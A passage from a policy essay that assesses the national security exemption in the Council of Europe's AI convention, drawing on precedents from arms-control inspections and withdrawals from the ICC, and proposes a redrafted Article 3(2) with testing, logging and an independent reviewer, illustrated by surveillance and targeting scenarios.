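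No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this works against a state with something to hide. Governments have held trial inspections, including one in the United States. The OPCW announced the end of that trial on 1 August 2001, a week after the US government had rejected a draft system of visits for biological weapons. Routine inspections, which check what a state has declared and carry no accusation, are common. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 in over 80 states between 1997 and June 2014.

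When suspicions arose, members chose gentler methods than a challenge inspection. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes responses ranging from informal clarifications to technical assistance. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the case for a first challenge, but members relied on a special investigation team instead. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the team's findings were the first in which the organisation's staff formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

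Managed access came closest to a real test in a nuclear dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that Iran had once done weapons research at Parchin, a military site, and in early 2012 it asked to visit. Iran agreed only in 2015, and its own staff took the samples under an arrangement with the agency. By then Iran had done extensive work on the site, which the agency said had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The agency still concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. Restricted access can therefore produce a finding, but a three-year delay harms verification far more than covering a machine does. On balance, managed access is good evidence that secrecy and inspection are compatible in principle, but there is little evidence that it catches cheats.

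### Delayed exit

Ukraine's case showed how little a delayed-exit rule can achieve in wartime.

The rule works better if liability for past acts continues after a state leaves. The Philippines announced in March 2018 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty requires a year's notice and preserves proceedings that have already begun. The court continued to investigate killings committed in the government's campaign against drugs before the withdrawal took effect. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant, though they might not have done so if he had not fallen out with his successor. There is some evidence, then, that delayed exit preserves responsibility for past acts, but very little that it prevents new ones. The AI convention requires only about three months' notice.

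### Article 3(2) redrafted

The redraft below would replace the national security exemption in Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention. It uses the best-supported features: a narrow purpose, records, a reviewer with a security clearance and a secure job, and a procedural core. It also borrows the main idea of managed access, because doing so adds little burden. It leaves out a sunset clause because national renewals tend to be routine, and a longer notice period because that belongs elsewhere in the treaty.

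> (a) A Party may restrict a duty under this Convention for a particular use of an AI system, as far as is necessary and proportionate to protect an essential national security interest.
>
> (b) No restriction removes the duty to test a system before its first use, to log each use and its purpose, or to open the tests and logs to the reviewer.
>
> (c) The reviewer shall be independent of the agency, hold the necessary clearances, serve a fixed term, be removable only for serious misconduct, and have the power to stop a use. In an emergency the agency may begin first, but must inform the reviewer within three working days.
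>
> (d) An agency that shields a source or a foreign partner's secret from the reviewer must show by other means that the shielded material does not conceal a breach.
>
> (e) A public body that takes over a system from security or defence use shall record its origin, inform the reviewer, and test the system again for the new use. Any restriction made for the earlier use ends.
>
> (f) Each Party shall declare the types of use it restricts, and publish each year the number of restrictions, reviews and orders to stop.

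Paragraph (a) is close to what CINGO, the non-governmental organisations' body, asked for during the talks. The declaration in paragraph (f) has a precedent in Article 3, which requires each state to declare how it will deal with private companies.

An army officer might use software that ranks buildings as possible targets. Neither the current text nor the redraft would apply, because Article 3(4) separately excludes national defence. For the same reason, the redraft would not have applied to the American strike in Minab, even if the United States had been a party. The redraft would make a difference only if a civilian intelligence service prepared the list. Such a service can now rely on the exemption, although human rights law and the law of armed conflict still bind it. Under the redraft, it would have to test how often the software mistakes a school for a barracks and log the date of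 each image. Covering the army would require amending Article 3(4), which the Council of Europe's statute makes difficult.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a crowd surveillance system to scan the 50,000 people at a rally and says it is looking for a bomber. The convention's present text requires no log and no reviewer. Under the redraft, the agency may start at once but has to record whom it searched for. If 20 of its 1,000 searches are for journalists, a reviewer who picks 100 entries at random has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and about a 99 per cent chance with 200 entries. This assumes that the log is complete and that the reviewer can recognise a journalist's name. Falsifying the log would defeat the check, but several people would have to take part.

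Suppose an army trains a model to spot armed men from drones, and two years later the police want to use it on football crowds. The present text probably covers the police use, since it has nothing to do with defence, but doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator where the model came from. The redraft puts the duty on the police, who are already within the convention, so the defence exclusion is unaffected. The police would have to test the model on football supporters, whose flagpoles may look like rifles from above. If the police claimed a national security purpose of their own, they could again restrict some duties, but the tests and the log would remain.

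Under the redraft, more people would know secrets, though the reviewer's staff would be small, and the best-known leaks have come from agencies' own employees and contractors. A bigger worry is that foreign services may share less if an outsider can read what they send. Paragraph (d) reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. An enemy would learn little from yearly totals.

The emergency rule resembles British practice, in which an urgent warrant takes effect at once and a judge has three working days to approve or cancel it. The main delay comes from testing, because an agency could not use a new tool on the night it arrived and would have to use one it had already tested. In a few cases, the agency could miss a suspect as a result.

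The largest drawback would probably be the loss of signatories. The United States would almost certainly have refused to sign, given its resistance to outside judgement of security claims and its new law on dismissals. Israel would probably have refused too, and France, which pushed for the exemption in the AI Act, would have opposed the text. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands would have had less reason to object, since each already has a security-cleared reviewer who can block some operations. But signing alone has brought few duties so far, because only the EU had ratified by late October 2026.

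A state that supports the redraft could adopt it without waiting for the others. The present clause permits parties to exclude security work from the convention but does not require it. A parliament could therefore write paragraphs (a) to (f) into national law and apply them to its army as well. That state would then lose some secrecy and speed, while its rivals and some of its allies kept the wider exemption.
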